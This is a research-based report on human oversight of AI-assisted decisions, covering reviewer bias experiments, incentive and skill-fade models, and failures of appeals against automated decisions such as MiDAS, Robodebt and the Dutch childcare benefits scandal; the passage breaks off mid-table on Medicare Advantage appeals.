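Recruiters went along with the better AI in about 74% of cases. Combined with their published accuracy, this gives a rough estimate that they corrected half of its errors and overturned a fifth of its correct recommendations. The AI made nearly six correct recommendations for every wrong one, so the recruiters introduced far more errors than they fixed. This estimate is not very reliable, because the same calculation gives an implausibly high catch rate for the weaker AI. The results for the practically perfect AI are easier to interpret. Recruiters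 in that group knew that it was right more than 99% of the time, yet they went against it in about 15% of cases, nearly always wrongly.

Collins also doubts that the AI's accuracy caused the differences between the groups. The instructions said the better AI performed "very well" with "a few mistakes", and the weaker one "well" with "some mistakes". Perhaps the recruiters reacted to this wording. If so, an employer could keep the better AI and describe it more cautiously. Only a new experiment that varies the wording and the accuracy separately could show which caused the differences.

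### Reviewers with preferences of their own

In the Joint Research Centre's experiment on hiring and lending, which the EDPS cites, people both resisted the AI and followed it. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, gives the full account. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do sums and play a game about repaying money. They used the results as the "performance" of job and loan applicants and trained AI systems to predict it. Then 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

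About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest had a "generic" AI that used both, and it favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals didn't follow either AI closely. Even when an AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by following every recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

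The generic AI, which was discriminatory, still affected whom the professionals chose. Those who decided alone somewhat favoured women. Those with the fair AI showed no such preference, and those with the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians. The professionals' own preferences also affected their choices, by about the same amount with or without an AI. Those who preferred male or German applicants chose more of them in every group.

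This kind of error is especially hard to catch in prior review. If a manager picks a man over a slightly better qualified woman, the choice may have many innocent explanations. The pattern appears only over hundreds of choices, so even an attentive reviewer who sees one pair of applicants at a time cannot detect it. The Joint Research Centre's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025) therefore recommends continuously monitoring the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. It also recommends clearer guidance on when to override the AI, which the professionals themselves had asked for.

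### Where people add something

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input.

On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by a small margin of 0.23 standard deviations. They did better than people alone, by a larger margin of 0.64. The comparison with people alone may matter most to a hospital that has to keep a doctor in charge. An organisation deciding whether to add a reviewer to an AI needs the comparison with the better of the two, at least where that is the AI.

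The average combines two opposite results: people and AI together outperformed either alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better at the task, but adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues give the example of a team that ran three tasks with the same interface and an equally accurate AI. In one, spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In another, identifying birds in photographs, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people scored 81% and the two together 90%. To get from 73% to 90%, the participants must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per hundred pictures, or 63%.

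Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. That would be a problem for many plans to use reviewers, because organisations tend to automate the tasks that AI does better than people. The experiments predate most current models, and AI has overtaken people at many more tasks since 2023. If the pattern still holds, adding a reviewer should now lower accuracy more often. Anthropic's later study suggests at least that an AI can still influence experienced professionals.

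A person who is worse than the AI on average can still be better on some cases, so learning-to-defer systems give each case to whichever is likely to do better. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that tested the wider idea of dividing the work by assigning separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. The combinations did slightly better than either alone, but the gain could be due to chance because there were so few results.

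Most laboratory tasks also take away one of a reviewer's main advantages, knowing something the AI doesn't. When the task is to identify a bird in a photograph, both see the same image. Child welfare work is different, and The Parliament Magazine cites child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's wrong advice as evidence that human oversight can work. In one well-known case, at a child abuse hotline in Pennsylvania, an algorithm scored the risk to a child from administrative records, while staff also knew what the caller had alleged. A technical fault made some scores wrong, and Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow those scores, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval.

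In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals said they contributed by judging an applicant's particular situation and "soft" qualities, which they thought they could do better than the AI. The experiment could not show whether they were right, because they saw only six facts about each applicant and the AI had most or all of them. Employers can let reviewers phone the applicant or open an older file, which gives them a better chance of catching an error than reading the AI's summary does.

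### Judging first and other changes to the task

One possible remedy for anchoring is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists who looked for abnormalities in X-rays. Those who recorded their judgement first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and they didn't take longer. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

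Judging first can therefore raise both the catch rate and the wrongful-change rate, and whether it reduces errors overall depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the AI is wrong in 30% of cases, as in the mammography experiment, each extra percentage point in the wrongful-change rate cancels a gain of about 2.3 points in the catch rate. If it is wrong in 2% of cases, like the invented insurer's AI, each extra point cancels a gain of 49 points. When the AI is accurate, sending disagreements to a second person is probably safer than letting the reviewer's first judgement stand. Judging first also works best for short tasks. A radiologist can read an X-ray before seeing the AI's answer, but an analyst would have to repeat much of a long analysis to form an independent view.

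Other common proposals have less support. On the website of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch suggests showing how probable each AI output is, teaching users how the system reasons, and making sure they feel accountable for their decisions. But Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither confidence levels nor explanations made a significant difference across their experiments. The opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine describes a new experiment by its authors in which people did not learn to ignore poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

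One reason may be that an explanation gives the reviewer more to read but no independent way to check the answer. Some Claude users interviewed by Anthropic have a more practical approach. They make the model quote the source text before it gives a recommendation, so they can compare the quotation with the document. Interviewees gave 18 accounts of missing an error by Claude, and half of those people said the experience had changed how they work, though nobody measured whether they now miss fewer errors.

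How an employer sets up the job also matters. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI's grading of student tests. The reviewers had 20 minutes for 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier with approaches that gave them a purpose, such as looking for the AI's typical weaknesses or making sure borderline cases got a fair grade. They also wanted a clear role and a chance to discuss cases with other reviewers.

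This agrees with the economic case for selective review, and people plausibly pay more attention when their task is interesting. But Faas and colleagues studied what reviewers need and how they experience the work, not how many grading errors they found, so a pleasant interface might not help reviewers catch more errors.

### Must an organisation show that its reviewers work?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 such policies and argues that they get the burden of proof wrong by assuming that people can do the job. Green considers this assumption false because the evidence suggests that people are unable to oversee algorithms in the way the policies expect. If he is right, requiring a reviewer wastes her time and makes a flawed or controversial algorithm look acceptable, because the public hears that a human has the last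 word. It also lets the vendor and the agency blame the front-line employee who approved the decision when the algorithm does harm, as in Elish's "moral crumple zone".

Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and show evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after approval. In a policy brief on the AI Act, Walter (2023) similarly argues for using human reviewers only where they are proven to prevent harm effectively in the case in question.

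The experiments partly support the argument that bad review is a reason to improve review. Very experienced readers kept their judgement in the aneurysm study, people corrected most of the AI's bird errors, and the hotline staff often resisted wrong scores. Reviewers with the right skills and information can do useful work, so Green's claim is too strong if it means that people can never oversee an algorithm.

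But the reply doesn't remove the need for evidence. Explanations looked like an improvement but made no reliable difference, and judging first had a drawback of its own. An organisation can't know whether redesigning its review helped until it measures the result, which is most of what Green asks for. Some redesigns may also make the problem of blame worse. Dratsch's suggestion that users should feel accountable might make a radiologist more careful, but it would only make a caseworker with 15 seconds per file easier to blame.

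Green's other objection, that oversight makes bad systems acceptable, would still apply after a very good redesign. A benefits agency's reviewers could catch nearly every wrong calculation but have no say over an algorithm that sends investigators mostly to immigrant families. Somebody has to decide, outside case-by-case review, whether the agency should use the system at all.

The proposal carries its own risk. If "works" means that reviewers catch nearly everything, hardly any review will pass, and an agency might respond by dropping the reviewers and keeping the AI. A reviewer who catches a fifth of the errors can still be worth having if she rarely changes a correct decision to a wrong one. A fairer test compares the AI alone, the staff alone, and the staff reviewing the AI, all on the same cases. Vaccaro and colleagues included only experiments that measured all three.

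An agency could run such a test before launch, on old cases whose right answers it knows. If the cases include 40 AI errors and reviewers catch about half, the measured catch rate would be accurate to within roughly 15 percentage points, which is enough to tell useful reviewers from useless ones. The wrongful-change rate takes many more cases to measure. At the 0.75% rate that wiped out the invented insurer's surplus, reviewers would wrongly change three of every 400 correct decisions, and a test with 100 correct decisions might show none.

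## Why is careful review harder to sustain as AI gets better?

Reviewers may catch a smaller share of an AI's errors after launch, and an improvement in the AI may be the cause. An organisation that relies for years on a pre-launch finding that its reviewers catch half of the errors could miss this decline. When errors become rare, a reviewer gains less by looking carefully. She also does less of the underlying work herself, and may slowly lose the skill she needs to recognise errors. An employer has to deal with these two problems separately, because a bonus for careful review can't restore lost skill.

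### Why attention gets more expensive

Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call the problem of motivating reviewers the "human-AI contracting paradox". Reviewers must carefully check output that is almost always correct, and the employer must pay them more to do so as the AI improves. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a rational employer may respond by delaying the adoption of a better AI, by relying on it entirely and accepting occasional failures, or by choosing a less reliable one because it keeps people alert.

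*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) calculates how fast the price of careful review rises as AI gets better. In its model, the AI is wrong with probability p, and the reviewer chooses an effort e between 0 and 1. Effort costs her c(e) and gives her a probability q(e) of correcting the AI when it is wrong. The employer can't observe her effort and pays her according to whether the final answer is right.

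In the simplest case, q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2. Half effort then catches half of the errors and costs the reviewer 0.125 units. If she receives R units for each correct answer, her expected gain from a case is

R(1 − p + pe) − e²/2.

A little more effort raises the reviewer's expected pay at the rate Rp and her burden at the rate e, so she stops where e = Rp. To keep her effort at 0.5, the employer must set R at 0.5/p, which is 25 units when the AI errs in 2% of cases and 250 units when it errs in 0.2%.

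Almost all of this money pays for answers that the AI got right without the reviewer's help. At an error rate of 2%, a reviewer who accepts everything earns an average of 24.5 units per case, and one who works at half effort earns 24.75. Suppose the reviewer at the invented insurer values the effort of a full check at €8, which makes one unit €16. The reward per correct claim would then have to be €400 at first and €4,000 after the AI improves, which is more than the €3,000 of harm that an uncorrected error does.

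Yin and colleagues prove that if pay rises in a straight line with the number of correct answers, and the reviewer doesn't mind risk, expected pay must be at least C/p, where C depends on the effort the employer wants. This holds even if the employer checks only a random sample of the answers. Their second theorem covers any rule that rewards correctness, including bonuses for high overall accuracy and pay for agreeing with colleagues. The minimum payment still grows without limit as p approaches zero, but for a reviewer who doesn't mind risk it grows much more slowly, in proportion to log(1/p). When p falls from 2% to 0.2%, 1/p grows tenfold, while log(1/p) grows by only about 59%.

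An employer can avoid the second result by rewriting the payment rule as the AI improves, because the proof requires a single rule that works at every error rate. Suppose the error rate is 0.2%, and the reviewer gets about 412 units if all 500 cases in a batch are correct and nothing otherwise. In the simple case she again chooses an effort of 0.5, and her pay averages 250 units per batch, whereas the first scheme paid that much per case. The new scheme is harsh, though, because at that effort about two batches in five contain an error, and she earns nothing for them. Someone also has to establish the right answer in all 500 cases.

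The theorems assume that reviewers care only about money and effort. Many doctors and caseworkers also take pride in their work, but that may not be enough to keep them reviewing carefully. In Dell'Acqua's study, recruiters made less effort with the better AI despite a bonus for accuracy. This fits the theory but doesn't show how fast the pay needed for careful review rises as AI improves.

Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, reach a similar conclusion from a different assumption, that AI makes acceptable work much easier and careful work only a little easier. In their model, careful work always succeeds and careless work sometimes does. To get careful work, the firm must pay at least the value in money of the extra effort it takes, divided by the probability that careless work fails. AI increases that extra effort, so the required wage rises. The firm may then turn the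 job into a low-effort, low-paid one, and in some cases both the firm and the worker end up worse off.

Mistaken beliefs about an AI's ability can make careful review even harder to sustain. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models people who overrate an AI and cut their own effort too far, so that over some range a larger AI lowers joint performance. Telling them how good the AI is helps in that case. It would not help in the model of Yin and colleagues, where the reviewer already knows the true error rate and slackens because of it.

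A better AI is still worth buying, even if its reviewers become less alert. If the hypothetical insurer kept the AI that errs in 2% of claims so that its reviewers stayed alert, it would pay €0.8 million for review and still suffer €3.0 million of harm from the errors they missed. The improved AI would cause €0.6 million of harm with no review at all. The paradox matters most where a single error can be disastrous, because organisations in that position want both the better AI and attentive reviewers.

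### Paying for planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose that employers mix in sentinel tasks, which are cases with a planted AI error and a known right answer, and pay reviewers a bonus for each one they correct. These planted errors don't become rarer as the AI improves. A reviewer can't tell which cases are sentinel tasks, so she has a reason to check every case carefully. If a share ρ of her cases are sentinel tasks and the bonus is b, her expected bonus per case at effort e is ρbe, and she chooses e = ρb. With 5% sentinel tasks and a bonus of 10 units, her effort is 0.5. Her effort doesn't depend on the AI's error rate, so it stays at 0.5 however good the AI becomes.

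She earns 10 units on half of the 5%, so the bonuses cost an average of 0.25 units per case. At the insurer, that adds €4 to the €8 cost of each review. The scheme keeps the catch rate up, but reviewing every claim still isn't worthwhile once the AI errs in only 0.2% of them.

Yin and colleagues tested the scheme on real survey and protein data, but with simulated reviewers whose responses to bonuses roughly matched the model. The scheme still did better than the alternatives in one test where the simulated reviewers responded only 25% to 75% as strongly as the employer expected. Human reviewers may differ in other ways, above all by learning to spot the planted items.

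If 5% of cases are planted errors but a reviewer thinks an ordinary case has only a 4% chance of being one, she lowers her effort from 0.5 to 0.4. If she can always tell which cases are planted, she has no reason to check the ordinary ones. Planted errors are hardest to spot when they are real mistakes the AI made in the past. However, an organisation whose AI rarely errs has few of these to reuse, and they may come from an older version that failed in different ways.

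Invented errors are easier to produce in quantity, but they can train reviewers to look for the wrong things. A claims handler who keeps finding swapped digits may get very good at spotting them but still miss misread policy clauses. Altered numbers are also hard to use as tests, because a careful reviewer may reasonably accept a small change and anyone will notice a large one. Yin and colleagues think realism matters less in tasks like proofreading, where most of the effort goes into finding the error, because the reviewer has to read closely either way.

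Another assumption in the model is that reviewers never change a correct answer to a wrong one. A reviewer who earns a bonus for correcting errors, and loses nothing for false alarms, has a reason to change answers that look doubtful but are right. Even a low rate of such changes can cancel the benefit of review, so any bonus scheme should also count them.

Planted errors can also do harm. If the insurer planted errors in 5% of 100,000 live claims and reviewers caught half of them, 2,500 wrong decisions would take effect, compared with about 100 from the improved AI's own errors. So the insurer should plant errors only in copies of closed cases, or use software that restores the right answer before the decision takes effect. Copies are safer but easier to recognise, at least for a reviewer who phones the customer and learns that the claim was paid last year.

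### How skill fades

Lisanne Bainbridge described the second problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). Automation takes over the routine work that kept people able to handle abnormal cases, then leaves them to handle those cases. An operator who steps in only when something goes wrong needs more skill than before and has had less practice. The most successful automatic systems may therefore need the most spending on training.

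Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, express this irony as a condition for keeping a worker's skill constant:

h_min = γ / (φπ + γ).

- h is the share of cases that a person works through herself instead of leaving them to the AI, and h_min is the smallest share that prevents her skill from declining.
- π is the probability that the AI fails, much like p above.
- φ is the rate at which she learns by working through cases, and in this model she learns only when the AI fails.
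- γ is the rate at which her skill fades when she leaves cases to the AI.

The reviewer gains skill in proportion to φπh and loses it in proportion to γ(1 − h). Her skill holds steady when the two are equal, which gives h_min = γ/(γ + φπ). As the AI gets more reliable, π falls and h_min rises toward 1.

In *The Institutional Window*, Bauer (2026) applies the formula to five occupations. For software development he uses γ = 0.55, φ = 0.60 and π = 0.30, which gives 0.55/0.73, or about 75%. For radiology he uses γ = 0.45, φ = 0.40 and π = 0.10, which gives 0.45/0.49, so radiologists would have to work through about 92% of cases without letting the AI decide. If the radiology AI failed in only 1% of cases, that share would rise to 99%.

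These percentages are only illustrations, because Bauer assumed the rates of learning and forgetting. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that people learn only from the AI's failures. A radiologist who reads a scan herself surely gets some practice even if the AI would have read it correctly. Bauer calculates that if such a case teaches half as much as a failure, the share for radiology drops from 92% to 67%. If it teaches just as much, the share is 53% however reliable the AI is. He doubts that checking correct output teaches much, and cites the mammography experiment. But the radiologists in that experiment saw the suggestion first, so it provides little evidence about the value of reading a scan unaided.

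Employers also have less reason to preserve workers' skills as the AI improves. In Singh and colleagues' model, a firm keeps people involved because it may need them when the AI fails, so it gains less from involving them as failures become rarer. It concentrates practice on its least skilled workers because they cost the least to bring up to a useful standard. But if workers can leave for a job that teaches them more, practice becomes a way to attract them, and the firm may offer most of it to its better workers.

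*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) simulates organisations in which people look for errors with the help of an automated checker. Each organisation decides how much practice and training to pay for, knows that unused skill fades, and bears the full harm of every missed error. After working well for a long period, the checker breaks down.

| Automated checker | Errors found while it works | Errors found when it first fails | Errors found after ten periods without it |
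|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the best checker has stopped routine practice altogether. It had good reason to stop, since over a long history it misses 8.8% of errors, while the organisation with the weakest checker misses 15.0%. It does worse only during breakdowns, when it misses 41.3% of errors and the other misses 23.0%. An organisation that cares about average harm can let the skill decline, but one that must never fall below a certain standard, such as a hospital or a power station, has to maintain skill that it hardly ever uses.

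An organization has to train its reviewers before their skill falls to the minimum they need. If skill fades by 10% per period and new training takes four periods to have an effect, reviewers must start with 37% more skill than the minimum to stay above it until the training takes effect.

### Have people actually lost skill?

The best-known measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied only examinations done without AI, by 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the centres introduced an AI detection aid, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

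A before-and-after comparison alone can't show that AI caused the fall, because the patients or the season may have made the difference. Bauer notes that the paper has since been corrected to restore a variable missing from the analysis. In their letter about the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that the doctors may have shifted attention to other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole bowel lining. They think this is harmful only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that better trials should follow.

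A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori (who also worked on the Polish study) and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. For inexperienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% after its removal. After adjusting for differences between patients and other factors, the researchers found no significant difference in either group between the periods before and after AI.

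This study is stronger than the Polish one in one respect, because the researchers planned its three phases in advance. But all the doctors went through the phases in the same order, there was no comparison group, and three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval still includes a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The AI also had no detectable effect on them while they used it, so they may never have come to rely on it. The two studies don't settle whether experienced endoscopists lose skill.

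The evidence on beginners is mixed as well. Singh and colleagues cite two experiments. In one, programmers who relied on AI to learn a new code library were later worse at reading and debugging code unaided. In the other, school students with an unrestricted AI tutor solved more problems while they had it, then scored below classmates who had never used it. By contrast, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective study of six endoscopists, found that training with AI improved their later examinations. An AI that points out polyps may teach trainees what they look like, whereas one that writes the code can leave learners with nothing to work out.

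### What it costs to keep people in practice

One remedy is rotation, in which reviewers regularly go back to doing the work themselves. American reactor operators follow a similar rule, described by Gan and Gan. To keep an active licence, they must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role each quarter. That is roughly a tenth of a full-time job. Anyone who falls short must do 40 hours under supervision before returning. Operators also pass a test every year and rehearse abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary. Airline pilots need three takeoffs and landings within the previous 90 days in the type of aircraft they fly.

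For an office, the cost of keeping reviewers in practice depends on how much practice they need. When the invented insurer reviews only the riskiest tenth of its claims, review takes 2,500 hours a year and yields a net gain of €100,000. If reviewers also spent a tenth of their working time deciding claims without AI, that would add about 280 hours, or €9,000. If they needed to spend nine tenths of their time on such practice, as the formula suggests for radiology, the extra hours would cost €720,000 and review would no longer be worthwhile. Nobody has measured which share is closer to what claims handlers need, so it would make sense for the insurer to start with a tenth and test its reviewers' unaided work every few months.

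In medicine, practicing skills without AI can put patients at risk. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods with the AI switched off, in routine work or in simulation. In the Norwegian trial, inexperienced doctors found polyps in about 8 more patients per 100 with AI than they had before it, so they could miss polyps on an AI-free day. Simulation avoids this risk, and Gan and Gan cite evidence that it teaches some clinical skills better than traditional training does. For short tasks, having people judge before they see the AI's answer takes fewer resources and gives them practice on every case.

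Planted errors would cost the insurer about €44,000 a year on the same 10,000 claims (€40,000 in bonuses and €4,000 for reading the planted errors), not counting the work of making them. They could also help with skill if someone tells the reviewer afterwards what she missed, but by the formula they would not help much. For a radiology AI that fails in 1% of cases, adding 5% of planted failures lowers the necessary share of unaided work only from 99% to 95%.

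Practice has the most evidence, but most of it is indirect. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, in which recent flying predicted performance on a difficult manual approach better than total experience did. But good pilots may fly more, and none of the evidence Gan and Gan gather isolates how an employer changing the amount of practice affects workers' ability to detect errors unaided. Van de Sande and colleagues propose AI-free periods but don't test them. Labelling companies have long mixed in questions with known answers to check their workers, but Yin and colleagues have tested their bonus scheme only in simulations.

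Encouraging people to practise also doesn't ensure that they do. In 2013 the American aviation regulator encouraged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often, because it had seen more handling errors. Three years later, government auditors found that the regulator was poorly placed to determine how often pilots did so.

An organisation can also plan to need less skill when the AI is down. It could delay decisions, bring in a second automated checker, or tell reviewers to stop cases on weaker suspicion. In Gan and Gan's simulation, the organisation with the best checker found 21.5% of errors at the start of a breakdown when it wrongly flagged 5% of good cases, and 50.6% when it wrongly flagged 20%. The insurer could do the same with claims for a few days, but one in five honest customers would have to wait.

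## What happens when people try to overturn automated decisions?

When a reviewer misses an error, or nobody reviews the decision, the person harmed usually has to get the error corrected. She has to learn that an organisation has made a decision about her, find out why, and object before the deadline. She then has to reach someone with the authority to change the decision, and that person has to judge the case afresh. Finally, the organisation has to remedy the harm. People drop out at every step. If four in five of those who reach each step get through it, only about one in four get through all six.

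Two of the best-documented failures, in Michigan and Australia, involved simple automation without machine learning. They are still good evidence about reversing AI decisions, because someone who receives a wrong demand for money faces the same steps to contest it whether a neural network or basic arithmetic produced it.

### Michigan: accusations without clear reasons

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) used fixed rules to decide whether unemployed people qualified for benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud. From October 2013 to August 2015, it made many of its fraud findings without anyone checking them. According to Government Technology, Michigan's fraud penalties were the highest in the country, at four times the sum in question, and the state collected them from people's wages and tax refunds.

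Many fraud findings came from a crude calculation that averaged a claimant's quarterly wages over all 13 weeks. If a woman earned $6,500 in the first half of a quarter, lost her job, and claimed benefits for the second half, her wages would average $500 a week, and she would seem to have been working while she claimed to be unemployed. The state later re-examined a batch of 14,454 fraud cases and reversed 6,872 of them. Averaging accounted for 72% of those reversals, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

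The woman in the example could refute the accusation with her payslips, but only if she knew that it rested on an average. In Michigan, reversal failed because people lacked this kind of information. The state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified the people it accused, so they could not appeal in time (OPEN MINDS, *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud*, 2017). The auditor also told the agency to explain its accusations better (FOX 17, *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings*, 2016).

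Appeals settled only 4,955 of the roughly 67,700 fraud cases from this period, or 7%. Under pressure from a member of Congress and others, the agency then reviewed the 62,784 cases in which nobody had appealed. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) reports that the agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 cases MiDAS had decided alone and 44% of the 22,589 it had passed to an investigator. Human involvement may have helped, though the investigators probably saw different kinds of cases and still got nearly half of them wrong.

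Together that makes about 44,000 wrong fraud findings, or 70% of the cases without an appeal. The often-quoted error rate of 93% comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) describes. In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat. The fraud penalties were unjustified, but some of these people presumably still owed the original overpayment.

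The cases covered 49,910 people. In 2017, up to four years after the first accusations, the agency began refunding more than $20.8 million. According to Government Technology, officials should have known about the data problem more than a year before they stopped the automatic decisions. Michigan settled a class action over the scheme for another $20 million in 2022.

### Australia: rulings that changed nothing

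Australia's Robodebt scheme used the same kind of average on a national scale. The Department of Human Services compared the income welfare recipients reported each fortnight with a fortnightly average of their annual income from tax records. If the average was higher, it sent a demand. The scheme looked for overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. Some people therefore needed payslips that were years old to disprove a debt. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes others who could not respond at all because of disability, disadvantage or distress. The department passed some of the debts to private collectors.

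Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. Some of them got much further in their challenges than most of the accused in Michigan. They appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent reviewer of government decisions, whose members repeatedly rejected the averaging.

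These rulings helped almost nobody except the people who had brought the cases. The Federal Court of Australia's *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* explains that the tribunal hears first-level welfare cases in private and did not publish its decisions. The Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions" and kept averaging incomes. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* adds that an appeal to the tribunal's second level would have made the cases public, but the government never appealed. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted she had never read a 2017 ruling that the debts were not legally enforceable.

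People who challenged their debts failed to reach anyone with enough authority to end the scheme. A tribunal member could cancel one debt but could not stop the department from using the same method on the next person. In a 2021 judgment quoted in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review*, the Federal Court concluded that the government could have avoided the hardship by heeding the tribunal, or by appealing to a court for a final answer. Critics were attacking the scheme heavily by the end of 2016, but it continued for almost three more years.

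The government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, The New Daily (2023) reports, and in 2020 it agreed to a settlement worth A$1.2 billion. It also cut to zero the remaining debts that were based on averaging. Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, thought a further compensation scheme would be too complex and recommended higher welfare payments instead, according to SBS. In 2025 the government still agreed to pay victims another A$475 million. These payments could not undo all the harm. *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (Albanese) quotes Holmes as writing that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money". Her commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

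### The Netherlands: judges who applied the same rule

Machine learning was only part of the cause of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The Dutch tax administration pays parents childcare benefit in advance. If it found an irregularity, such as a missing signature or a small unpaid share of the fees, it could demand a whole year's benefit back, often more than €10,000. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the administration used a self-learning model to choose which applications to check. The model treated foreign nationality as a risk factor. Officials who received a high-risk file were not told why the model had picked it, so they could hardly have explained the reason to the parents.

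Appeals were hard to win because the size of the debt came from how people interpreted the law. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. A parent could understand the decision, object in time and reach a judge with full authority, and still lose because the judge applied the same rule as the tax office.

In December 2020 a parliamentary committee criticized judges as well as officials and legislators in its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*. The government resigned a month later and promised at least €30,000 to each wronged family. Tens of thousands of parents have since qualified, many after waiting more than ten years. By then some had lost their homes or marriages. Statistics Netherlands counted more than 1,000 children from affected families whom the authorities had placed in care, though nobody has shown how many of those placements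 the debts caused.

### How often Americans appeal insurance denials

American health insurers often pay for a treatment only if the doctor gets their approval first, a requirement called prior authorization. Insurers increasingly use AI to handle these requests. The data on appeals is unusually good for Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover more than half of the people in the government's health programme for older Americans.

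Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorization requests in 2024 and fully or partly refused 4.1 million of them, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals. In 80.7% of those appeals, the insurer fully or partly reversed its refusal.

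Newer figures cover 2025, but they come only from the largest insurers and don't include the number of appeals. In KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), the success rate for appeals over non-urgent requests is 67% in Medicare Advantage, 47% in private plans for people on low incomes (Medicaid) and 43% in the Affordable Care Act insurance marketplace. The fall from 80.7% to 67% in Medicare Advantage may reflect the different method more than any change in behaviour.

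Success rates vary widely by type of care. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) compares the overall figures with those that the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) found for requests for care after a hospital stay. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

| Refused requests | Appealed | Overturned when appealed | Share of all refusals overturned |
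|---|---|---|---|
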